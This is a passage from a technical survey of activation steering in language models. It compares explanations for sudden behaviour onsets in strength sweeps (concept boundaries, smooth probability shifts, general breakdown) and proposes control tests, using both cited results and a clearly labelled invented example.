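Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the straight path passes through regions the model doesn't normally use. On an evenly spaced ring of days, Monday and Friday are 154 degrees apart, so an activation midway along the line between them is only 22 percent as far from the centre as the days themselves and hardly specifies a day.

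However, unrelated tokens could become more likely even if the later layers work normally. Suppose logits depend linearly on the activation. At the Monday end, "Monday" has a logit of 10, while "Friday" and 200 tokens that are not days each have a logit of 0. At the Friday end, "Monday" and "Friday" swap logits. Halfway between, both have a logit of 5. The combined probability of the other 200 tokens is 40 percent there, up from 0.9 percent at either end, while each of the two days has a probability of 30 percent. Only four layers follow layer 28 in this model, so a roughly linear readout is plausible.

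*The Shape of Beliefs (2026)* reports a similar advantage for curved paths. When a model's predictions were steered toward a chosen distribution of numbers, a straight path led to predictions far from the target, and a curve fitted through the activations kept them closer. But a curve fitted through a few average activations can also leave the normal range. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering (2026)*, both the straight path from Sunday to Wednesday and the fitted curve left the cloud of activations from real prompts. In the paper's experiment on ages, the fitted curve produced an unnaturally long path through the output probabilities.

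In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) challenge the idea of a continuous ring more directly. They moved activations around the weekday ring at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The change was smoother at layer 28. The sensitivity of later layers to small changes at layer 2 had seven minima, one at each day of the week.

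They also looked for ordinary text that would produce activations between the days. Mentioning a time of day shifted a weekday's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. In tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them. Steering along the fitted curve at layer 2 therefore creates activations that natural text doesn't seem to produce, even though the curve passes through the real average for each of the seven days.

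The stepwise response at layer 2 resembles an onset threshold whose position depends on the weekdays. The steps come partly from the output vocabulary, since they became smaller but did not disappear when Gupta and colleagues excluded weekday tokens from the measurement. The steep part of each step is between two concepts and also in a region without natural activations, so the experiment doesn't show which of these makes it steep.

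The regions of low sensitivity also extend outward beyond the ring, like spokes, so an activation can be further out than any typical weekday's activation and still be no more sensitive to small changes. Leaving the normal range doesn't always make later layers unstable, and the direction of the move seems to matter.

### Earlier collapse in some directions

A 2026 study of style modulation heads, which are parts of the attention blocks that influence a model's style, found that steering toward extreme personas made text collapse at lower strengths than steering toward neutral ones. This suggests that breakdown depends on the direction of steering as well as its strength.

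Distance from the edge of the normal range can still explain the difference. Suppose ordinary activations range from −1 to 1 along some persona direction, and an activation starts at 0.5. A push of more than 0.5 toward the extreme takes it out of the range, but in the other direction it takes more than 1.5. The asymmetry is therefore evidence that the starting point matters, and it doesn't require later layers to treat extreme personas specially. The vectors may also differ in length, which alone would shift the thresholds if both directions used the same coefficients.

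A test by Aparin and Gaintseva controls for more of these differences. They took activations that they had already rotated to a given concept score γ and tilted the remaining part, the part perpendicular to the concept direction, sideways through an angle δ. With **s** for the concept direction, **u** for the original perpendicular direction and **q** for the sideways direction, all of length 1, the result is

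$$\|\mathbf{h}\|\left(\gamma\,\mathbf{s} + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,(\cos\delta\,\mathbf{u} + \sin\delta\,\mathbf{q})\right).$$

The length and the concept score are the same for every δ, but perplexity was lowest at δ = 0 in almost every case and rose as the tilt increased in either direction. This makes sense because **u** contains what the activation represented apart from the concept, and tilting replaces some of that with something else.

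The damage depended on **q**. Random directions harmed performance least, and principal components, along which activations vary most, harmed it most. Concept directions from the other datasets fell in between. Two activations with the same length, concept score and tilt can therefore lead to different performance. Because the most harmful directions weren't concept directions, the result favours an explanation based on how much the model uses a direction over one based on concept boundaries.

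Training can also change how much damage a vector does. Xu and colleagues trained vectors to increase preference for a concept while keeping the probability of both example answers high. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, a judge scored their vectors 1.65 out of 2 for concept, instruction-following and fluency combined, compared with 1.56 for the best alternative. The gain is small, but it suggests that part of the damage comes from parts of the vector that the target behaviour doesn't need.

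### How much of the onset the same cause could explain

General damage is unlikely to explain most onsets, because it doesn't depend on the sign of the push, whereas behaviour does. When α is near zero, cross-entropy rises in proportion to α², so opposite pushes do equal harm. A preference changes in proportion to α, so it rises with one push and falls with the other. In Gemma-9B, for instance, opposite pushes raised and lowered the rate of switching between clusters of words, which damage that was the same in both directions could not have done.

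Xu and colleagues found that preference log-odds changed steadily from the smallest steering strengths, while utility stayed near its maximum over a narrow range around zero. At least for their models and concepts, the shift toward the target therefore begins before there is much damage that could cause it.

Damage could still affect the results for behaviours that appear only near the breakdown threshold. A judge might count confused or gloomy text as malicious, as happened in the sweep toward evil in Gemma 3 1B. Damage could also weaken a behaviour that normally suppresses the target behaviour. For example, if steering made a model worse at recognising harmful requests, it would refuse fewer of them, and the harmful answers would look like an effect of the concept direction.

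If breakdown depends only on the size of the change to the activations, a random vector of the same length as a concept vector should make text incoherent at the same strength. If it depends on distance from ordinary activations, the two strengths should match once the random vectors also have the same covariance as real activations. In either case, cross-entropy should rise quadratically and then level off, and the text should end up as arbitrary tokens. If the onset of the target behaviour had the same cause, random vectors should also begin to change the model's answers at about the strength where that behaviour appears, though not toward the target.

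The limit at large α is also proven for random vectors, but the prediction about where coherence fails seems to be untested for them. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' additional experiments include normalised vectors, vectors from only ten pairs of texts, steering at the last token alone and several judges, but no sweep with a random vector. Xu and colleagues compared ways of obtaining a concept vector, but did not include a random vector either. Aparin and Gaintseva used random directions only to tilt activations they had already steered. They found that random tilts did the least harm, which suggests that an isotropic random vector would break the text at a larger α than a concept vector of the same length. A random vector with matched covariance lies mostly along the leading principal components, where tilting did the most harm, so it might break the text at as small an α as the concept vector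 does.

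## Tests that tell a concept boundary from a general breakdown

Researchers who see a behaviour switch on suddenly in a strength sweep may conclude that steering has carried the model's activations across a boundary between concepts. That conclusion rests on four claims:

1. The behaviour switches sharply as α rises.
2. The network is flat around real activations, so small moves barely change its later layers.
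3. The behaviour switches at the strength where the activation leaves the flat region.
4. The edge of the flat region separates one concept from another.

Experiments give some support to each claim separately. The claim that the behaviour switches at the concept boundary has the least support, because almost no one has measured both the behaviour and the boundary in the same sweep.

### Sharp switches without a boundary

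An S-shaped probability curve, a judge's cut-off or an influential first word can make a smooth change look sudden. *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of models trained to detect steering in their own activations, derives a threshold from a purely linear mechanism. Suppose ordinary activations vary with covariance **Σ**, and a linear detector checks for a known vector **v**. The signal, relative to ordinary variation, is

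$$\mathrm{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{\Sigma}^{-1}\mathbf{v}},$$

which rises in proportion to α. If the detector gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of unsteered activations, it will catch 1.8 percent of steered ones at a signal of 1, 14 percent at 2, 46 percent at 3, 82 percent at 4 and 97 percent at 5. *Steering Awareness* predicts a sharp threshold on this basis, and also predicts that detection will fail for vectors of the same length that point elsewhere. A threshold can therefore be specific to one direction without any plateau.

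Random sampling can also split answers into two kinds. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), correct and false answers started from the same internal state and diverged because of one random draw at the start of the answer.

The best test is to plot the log-odds between two tokens separately for each prompt, which removes sampling and judges from the measurement. So far, the log-odds curves that Xu and colleagues and Bigelow and colleagues measured have mostly started rising at the weakest steering strengths.

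### Flatness around real activations

A distance measure that grows with the square of a small push will look flat at first in any network. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* offers more direct evidence against a flat region. This 2026 paper steered at layer 16 and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence (how much two distributions differ) between the resulting SAE activations and those from a reference dataset at layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31. At every layer, the divergence followed a smooth, roughly parabolic curve as α changed, with its minimum at a similar α. A steady drift of activations toward the reference data would produce such a curve, with no flat stretch or step.

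These curves describe whole distributions, so they could hide steps that occur at different strengths for different tokens. The evidence for flat regions comes from single activations, as in Heimersheim and Mendel's comparison of real and random starting points. Individual activations can have sharp edges even when the average is smooth. To explain a particular sweep, a researcher therefore has to measure flatness for the same layer, vector and prompts.

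### Measuring the switch and the edge together

Finlayson and colleagues came closest to measuring both the later layers' response and the switch in output language. They recorded that response and the script of the most probable next token at the same angles between English and Chinese. But they removed all the preceding text except the beginning-of-sequence token, so the experiment doesn't show when a full answer to a real prompt would switch languages.

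Their steering results suggest that the basin's position carries some information about the best strength. The table gives the percentage of top choices on held-out text that were non-Chinese.

| How they chose the strength | Encyclopedia text | General web text |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed strength, tuned on encyclopedia text | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Slowest point of the neighbouring basin | 10.6% | 6.6% |
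| Best strength for each activation, by trial | 4.4% | 3.9% |

Aiming for the basin achieved about 9 percent of the possible improvement over a fixed strength on encyclopedia text and 37 percent on web text. This modest gain suggests that other things also determine which strength works. It doesn't refute the idea that behaviour switches at the basin's edge, because the slowest point in a basin isn't necessarily the best one.

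Ferreira da Silva's comparison on Qwen3 used generated text, but it covered only one pair of languages and had no matched random control. No published study appears to include such a control and measure, on the same prompts and vectors, both the plateau edge and the strength at which a behaviour first appears in full answers.

A study of this kind should locate the edge well before the final layers. Near the output, much of the change in an activation reflects the changed prediction, so the edge and the switch would coincide almost by definition. Finlayson and colleagues avoided much of this problem by measuring the response at layers 16 to 19.

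Thresholds should also be expressed as angles or relative sizes. If activation norms differ between prompts, the onset and the edge could rise and fall together in raw α even if they were otherwise unrelated.

### Whether the edge separates concepts

High sensitivity along a direction doesn't show that the direction represents the intended concept. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions in which a behavioural loss curves most sharply as the steering vector changes. Steering along these "sharp" directions reversed the intended behaviour in every condition tested, on 53 to 100 percent of inputs. The sharp directions made up 1 to 5 percent of the original vector's squared length. Removing them barely changed the vector's direction (cosine similarity above 0.974) but typically reduced the curvature by a factor of four.

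Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's measurement of the exponent *p* is better evidence, because it compares concept directions with mixtures of those same directions. But it doesn't show what happens beyond the edge. One way to find out is to check whether the model then uses the new concept in its computation.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, did this with a task whose rules they knew. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then altered the internal representation of one written state, leaving the visible text unchanged. The next state the model wrote followed from the altered one in 80 percent of cases in one version of the task and 91 percent in another, compared with about 2 percent after random edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move,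 the model's answer changed as the rules required, so the edit had given the model a state to work from and not just a different answer.

On the same task, they also tried a function vector, which is the averaged output of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. It produced the target next state on 64.3 percent of held-out examples, but only 5.7 to 13.4 percent of its squared length lay in the subspace that held the state. Later layers might have converted the rest into the same representation, but the result shows that two edits can produce similar behaviour while making very different immediate changes.

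A strength sweep could include a similar check. If a researcher steers toward Paris, the model's answers about the city's river, language and country should all change together after the switch. If only the word "Paris" becomes more likely, the steering may just be raising that token's logit.

### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations make different predictions for six tests.

| Test | Concept boundary | Smooth probability shift | General breakdown |
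|---|---|---|---|
| Matched random controls | Random pushes change little at the strength where the concept vector switches the behaviour | Random pushes shift the target's log-odds slightly, with no shared trend | Random pushes make text incoherent at about the same strength |
| Change in later layers as α rises | Small, then steep, then small again | Steady from the first step | Grows as coherence falls |
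| Second flat stretch after the switch | Present, with fluent answers that still depend on the prompt | Absent until normalisation levels the log-odds off | Only at extreme strengths, where the prompt no longer matters |
| More layers between steering and read-out | The flat parts get flatter and the edge steeper | No systematic sharpening | Damage may grow, for random vectors too |
| Constant-length rotation | The switch stays at about the same angle | The same gradual rise in log-odds at small angles | Breakdown moves to a larger angle if extra length caused it |
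| One concept across many prompts | The switch occurs at a similar position along the vector | The onset depends on each prompt's starting log-odds | Prompts that fail early do so for unrelated vectors too |

No single test separates all three. A random control mainly separates a concept effect from general damage, and the response of the later layers mainly separates a plateau from a smooth shift.

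Random directions can affect behaviour, so a random-direction control also needs to be compared with no steering. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model toward and away from a story category labelled SOCIAL, and used one random direction as a control. At strength 16, the random direction lowered the category's rate by 6.6 percentage points compared with no steering. Relative to the random direction, steering toward the category raised the rate by 23.7 points and steering away lowered it by 17.8, so steering toward looks stronger. Relative to no steering, the effects are about +17 and −24 points, so steering away looks stronger.

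Vector length also matters when comparing thresholds. *Genesis Steering* (2026) measured the lowest strength at which the model's response to each prompt switched between refusal and compliance. The vectors' original lengths differed by more than a factor of two, but the vectors needed similar strengths once scaled to equal length. Without the scaling, the longer vectors would have looked more effective only because of their length.

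A second flat stretch supports a concept boundary only if the answers remain fluent and still depend on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the logits also level off at extreme strengths. Finlayson and colleagues had a related problem with straight-line pushes, because a block's output approached the input plus a constant for activations with very large norms, so they used rotation instead.

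In the test with more layers, keeping the steering layer fixed and recording the response at successively later layers is safer, because moving the steering layer changes the activation length and may also change how well the vector works. *Look Before You Steer* tested steering at layer 36 of a nine-billion-parameter model, about 86 percent of the way through. Only 54 SAE features reached their steering threshold there, and most needed coefficients beyond the grid. A missing onset at a late layer might therefore mean only that the sweep stopped too soon.

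Rotation keeps an activation's length fixed, so extra length can't explain a breakdown under rotation. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that activation lengths at a given layer vary little between inputs, which is why its method restores the original length after steering. But Aparin and Gaintseva found that rotation can do more harm than addition at large angles. If text still breaks down under rotation, the cause could be unusual activation directions, the edge of the concept, or something else.

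The comparison across prompts needs a prediction for each prompt. Suppose a boundary lies at position *c* along a steering vector **v**, measured from zero in the vector's direction. A prompt with activation **h***ᵢ* will reach it at

$$\alpha_i = \frac{c - \hat{\mathbf{v}}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i}{\|\mathbf{v}\|},$$

where **v̂** is **v** scaled to length 1. If *c* is 40 and **v** has length 10, prompts that start at positions 0, 10 and 20 will switch at α = 4, 3 and 2. Different thresholds can therefore come from one fixed boundary. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* used similar reasoning for a loop that feeds a model's output back into it. An edge that appeared when every run began from the same state disappeared when the starting states were random, which supported a boundary between two basins. A change in the system's own dynamics would not have depended on the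 start.

However, a smooth shift could produce the same pattern of thresholds as a concept boundary, because a prompt that starts further along the vector may also start with higher log-odds. Distinguishing the two then depends on the shape of each curve below its onset. General breakdown would produce a more distinctive pattern. If some prompts begin close to the edge of the normal range, they should fail early under many unrelated vectors.

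### An illustrative sweep

The following numbers are invented. The random control vector has the same length as the concept vector and comes from a distribution with the covariance of real activations. The target rate and log-odds come from token probabilities, and a judge rates coherence out of 100. The last column gives the change at a later middle layer as a percentage of the typical distance between two unrelated prompts.

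For the concept vector:

| α | Target rate | Log-odds | Coherence | Later-layer change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | −6.0 | 95 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.30% | −5.8 | 95 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.41% | −5.5 | 94 | 7% |
| 3 | 73% | 1.0 | 90 | 60% |
| 4 | 83% | 1.6 | 85 | 66% |
| 5 | 88% | 2.0 | 20 | 140% |

For the random control:

| α | Target rate | Log-odds | Coherence | Later-layer change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
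| 0 | 0.25% | −6.0 | 95 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.25% | −6.0 | 95 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.27% | −5.9 | 94 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.30% | −5.8 | 92 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.45% | −5.4 | 86 | 45% |
| 5 | 4.7% | −3.0 | 22 | 135% |

The concept-boundary explanation fits the onset well. Between α = 2 and α = 3, the log-odds rise by 6.5 and the later-layer change rises from 7 to 60 percent. Both then change little up to α = 4, and the text remains coherent. The random control seems to leave its own plateau between α = 3 and α = 4, but the target stays rare. This fits the finding that concept directions tend to leave a plateau sooner than random ones, although the gap here is larger than in most experiments.

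A smooth shift fits the data less well. A straight line from log-odds of −6 at α = 0 to 1 at α = 3 would give target rates of 2.5 percent at α = 1 and 21 percent at α = 2, far above the rates in the table. A change in the dominant target token could bend the line, as it did in the example with "happy" and "ecstatic", but it would not explain why the later layers change a lot in one step and very little in the next.

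General breakdown explains the last row of each table, where both vectors reduce coherence to about 20, but not the switch at α = 3, where both leave the text fluent. The concept vector's target rate is highest at α = 5, where the text is mostly nonsense, so a researcher who looked only at that rate could mistake the collapse for the strongest steering.

Slightly different numbers would lead to a different conclusion. If the log-odds had been −3.7 at α = 1 and −1.3 at α = 2, and the later-layer change had risen by 20 points at each of the first three steps, a smooth shift would be enough to explain the results. If the random control's coherence had fallen to 40 at α = 3, general damage would be a serious alternative explanation, even though the text generated with the concept vector was still fluent.

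The grid is also too coarse to show that the later layers and the behaviour jump at the same strength. The later layers could jump at α = 2.1 and the behaviour at 2.9. If the two jumps were unrelated and each was equally likely to fall in any of the five intervals, they would still share an interval a fifth of the time. Extra runs between α = 2 and 3, repeated for each prompt, would show whether the two jumps shift together from prompt to prompt.

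### When onset and breakdown coincide

A target behaviour that first appears as the text becomes incoherent may be a product of the damage, or it may have started out too rare to see at lower strengths. Suppose the target's log-odds are −20 + 2α at steering strength α, and the text breaks down at α = 6. The log-odds there are −8, a probability of about 0.03 percent. The vector has raised the log-odds steadily, but no strength produces the behaviour often in coherent text.

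A sweep can also miss a window if its steps are too large. Steps in multiples of the residual stream's full length, the scale that *FearCaut-Qwen* rejected, could skip one, so the obvious remedy is to use smaller steps.

If the thresholds still coincide on a fine grid, the researcher can compare the probabilities of two fixed answers, as Xu and colleagues did. Log-odds that rise steadily before the collapse suggest a smooth shift. If they stay flat and then jump only with the concept vector, there may be a concept boundary just below the breakdown threshold. If random vectors cause similar jumps in either direction at the same strength, general damage is the simpler explanation.

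Some directions may do more damage than others because the model uses them heavily, whatever they represent. So even if steering along a random direction causes a breakdown only at a much higher strength, that doesn't prove the tested direction's threshold is a concept boundary.

### Random vectors that change the topic

Suppose adding a random vector makes a model write fluently about gardening when the prompt asked for a recipe. Then a fluent change of subject can occur without a vector chosen to represent a concept. The random vector might overlap with several features, or it might change one early word that leads the model to a different subject.

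*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) steered models to change only verb tense and aspect, but some answers changed topic completely when the task was to write any sentence. In this open task, successfully steered sentences scored 0.56 for similarity in meaning to their unsteered versions, compared with 0.69 when the model had to repeat a sentence. A topic change in open-ended writing is therefore weak evidence about what a vector represents.

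A random-direction control also has to use the same rule for setting coefficients as the concept vector. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) applied random directions at every block. These directions rarely worked with fixed coefficients but could be effective when the coefficients varied with the context. Varying when and how strongly to steer can apparently make up for an arbitrary direction.

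Several random vectors make a better control than one. Suppose a researcher tests 19 of them, and the concept vector changes the target more than any of them does. If the concept vector were just another draw from the same distribution, this would happen by chance one time in 20. The researcher could also take the random vector that produced text about gardening and apply it to other prompts. The direction might represent gardening after all if the output turned to that subject each time, but if the subject varied, the change would probably depend on the prompt.

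### Gradual behaviour despite a jump in later layers

The later layers may change abruptly while the target behaviour increases gradually. Averaging over prompts could cause this mismatch, so a researcher should compare both on the same individual prompts.

If the mismatch remains, most of the internal change may be irrelevant to the target. Let **x** be the activation just before the output matrix, after the final normalisation, and let **w** be the matrix's row for a given token. Apart from any fixed offset, the change in log-odds between a target token *T* and an alternative *A* is

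$$\Delta\log\frac{p(T)}{p(A)} = (\mathbf{w}_T - \mathbf{w}_A)\cdot\Delta\mathbf{x}.$$

Only the part of Δ**x** along **w***ₜ* − **w***ₐ*, the target's row minus the alternative's, affects this preference. A large jump perpendicular to it will change the distance between activations but not the log-odds, though it might affect the style of the answer or the probabilities of other tokens.

Finlayson and colleagues found some activations, mostly in the middle of unfinished words, that never produced a non-English token at any steering strength. Evidently, the model can continue a word it has started despite being steered toward another language. The overall rate of non-English tokens would then level off below 100 percent, and it could rise gradually even if the output switched abruptly at many individual token positions.

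If the target's log-odds rise smoothly for single prompts on both sides of an internal jump, that would support the claim that the network has flat regions but contradict the claim that crossing their edges causes the behaviour to start.

### Boundaries outside the normal range

A vector might first push an activation out of the normal range and then across a boundary where the target behaviour begins. The switch could be sharp and specific to the concept vector, and the output could stay fluent, but ordinary text would never lead the model across that boundary.

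Shih and colleagues' results fit this possibility. They tested function vectors for changing verbs from present to past tense in a Qwen model and for translating English to Spanish in a Llama model. They began with prompts whose examples were shuffled so that each input had the wrong answer, and compared them with prompts with correct examples. In Qwen, the vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median difference between the two prompts' activations. In Llama, they were 26 times as long. Vectors scaled down to the size of that difference had little effect.

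Replacing the activation at one layer with the one from the correct prompt produced less than 2 percent of the gain from replacing the activations at that layer and all later ones. The long steering vectors produced 54 percent of that gain in Qwen and 82 percent in Llama. In Llama, the effect was specific to the task's direction, whereas Qwen also responded to vectors of the same length in several other structured directions.

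These ratios don't prove that the steered activations were far outside the normal range. The researchers steered at blocks 7 and 8, where the final token may not yet contain much information about the task, so the natural difference could be very small compared with the residual stream. They also selected settings where steering worked strongly, so the ratios may not be typical. In *Genesis Steering*, by contrast, refusal typically switched after a push about as large as the natural difference between refusal and compliance.

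The signal formula from *Steering Awareness* gives a more direct measure of how unusual a push is. If the push is along a direction in which activations vary independently of other directions, the signal equals the length of the push divided by the standard deviation of activations along that direction. A push of length 10 is 2 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 5, and 20 if it is 0.5. An activation could still score as normal even if it is a combination that text never produces.

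Finlayson and colleagues test whether activations are natural or synthetic by measuring how their length changes as they pass through a layer. Natural activations usually grow moderately, whereas synthetic ones with the same mean and covariance often shrink. In Llama 3.1 8B, a simple cut-off on this growth separated the two kinds with an AUROC of up to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC was only 0.56 at layer 31, so the test's accuracy depends on the layer.

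Finlayson and colleagues tested the cut-off on synthetic activations, but a researcher could apply it at each step of a steering sweep. If the growth rate leaves its natural range at α = 2, and the target's log-odds jump at α = 4 while random control directions cause no similar jump, the concept-boundary and off-distribution explanations are both partly right. In that case, the later layers distinguish the concept direction from others, but the sweep gives no evidence that they use the same boundary on ordinary text.
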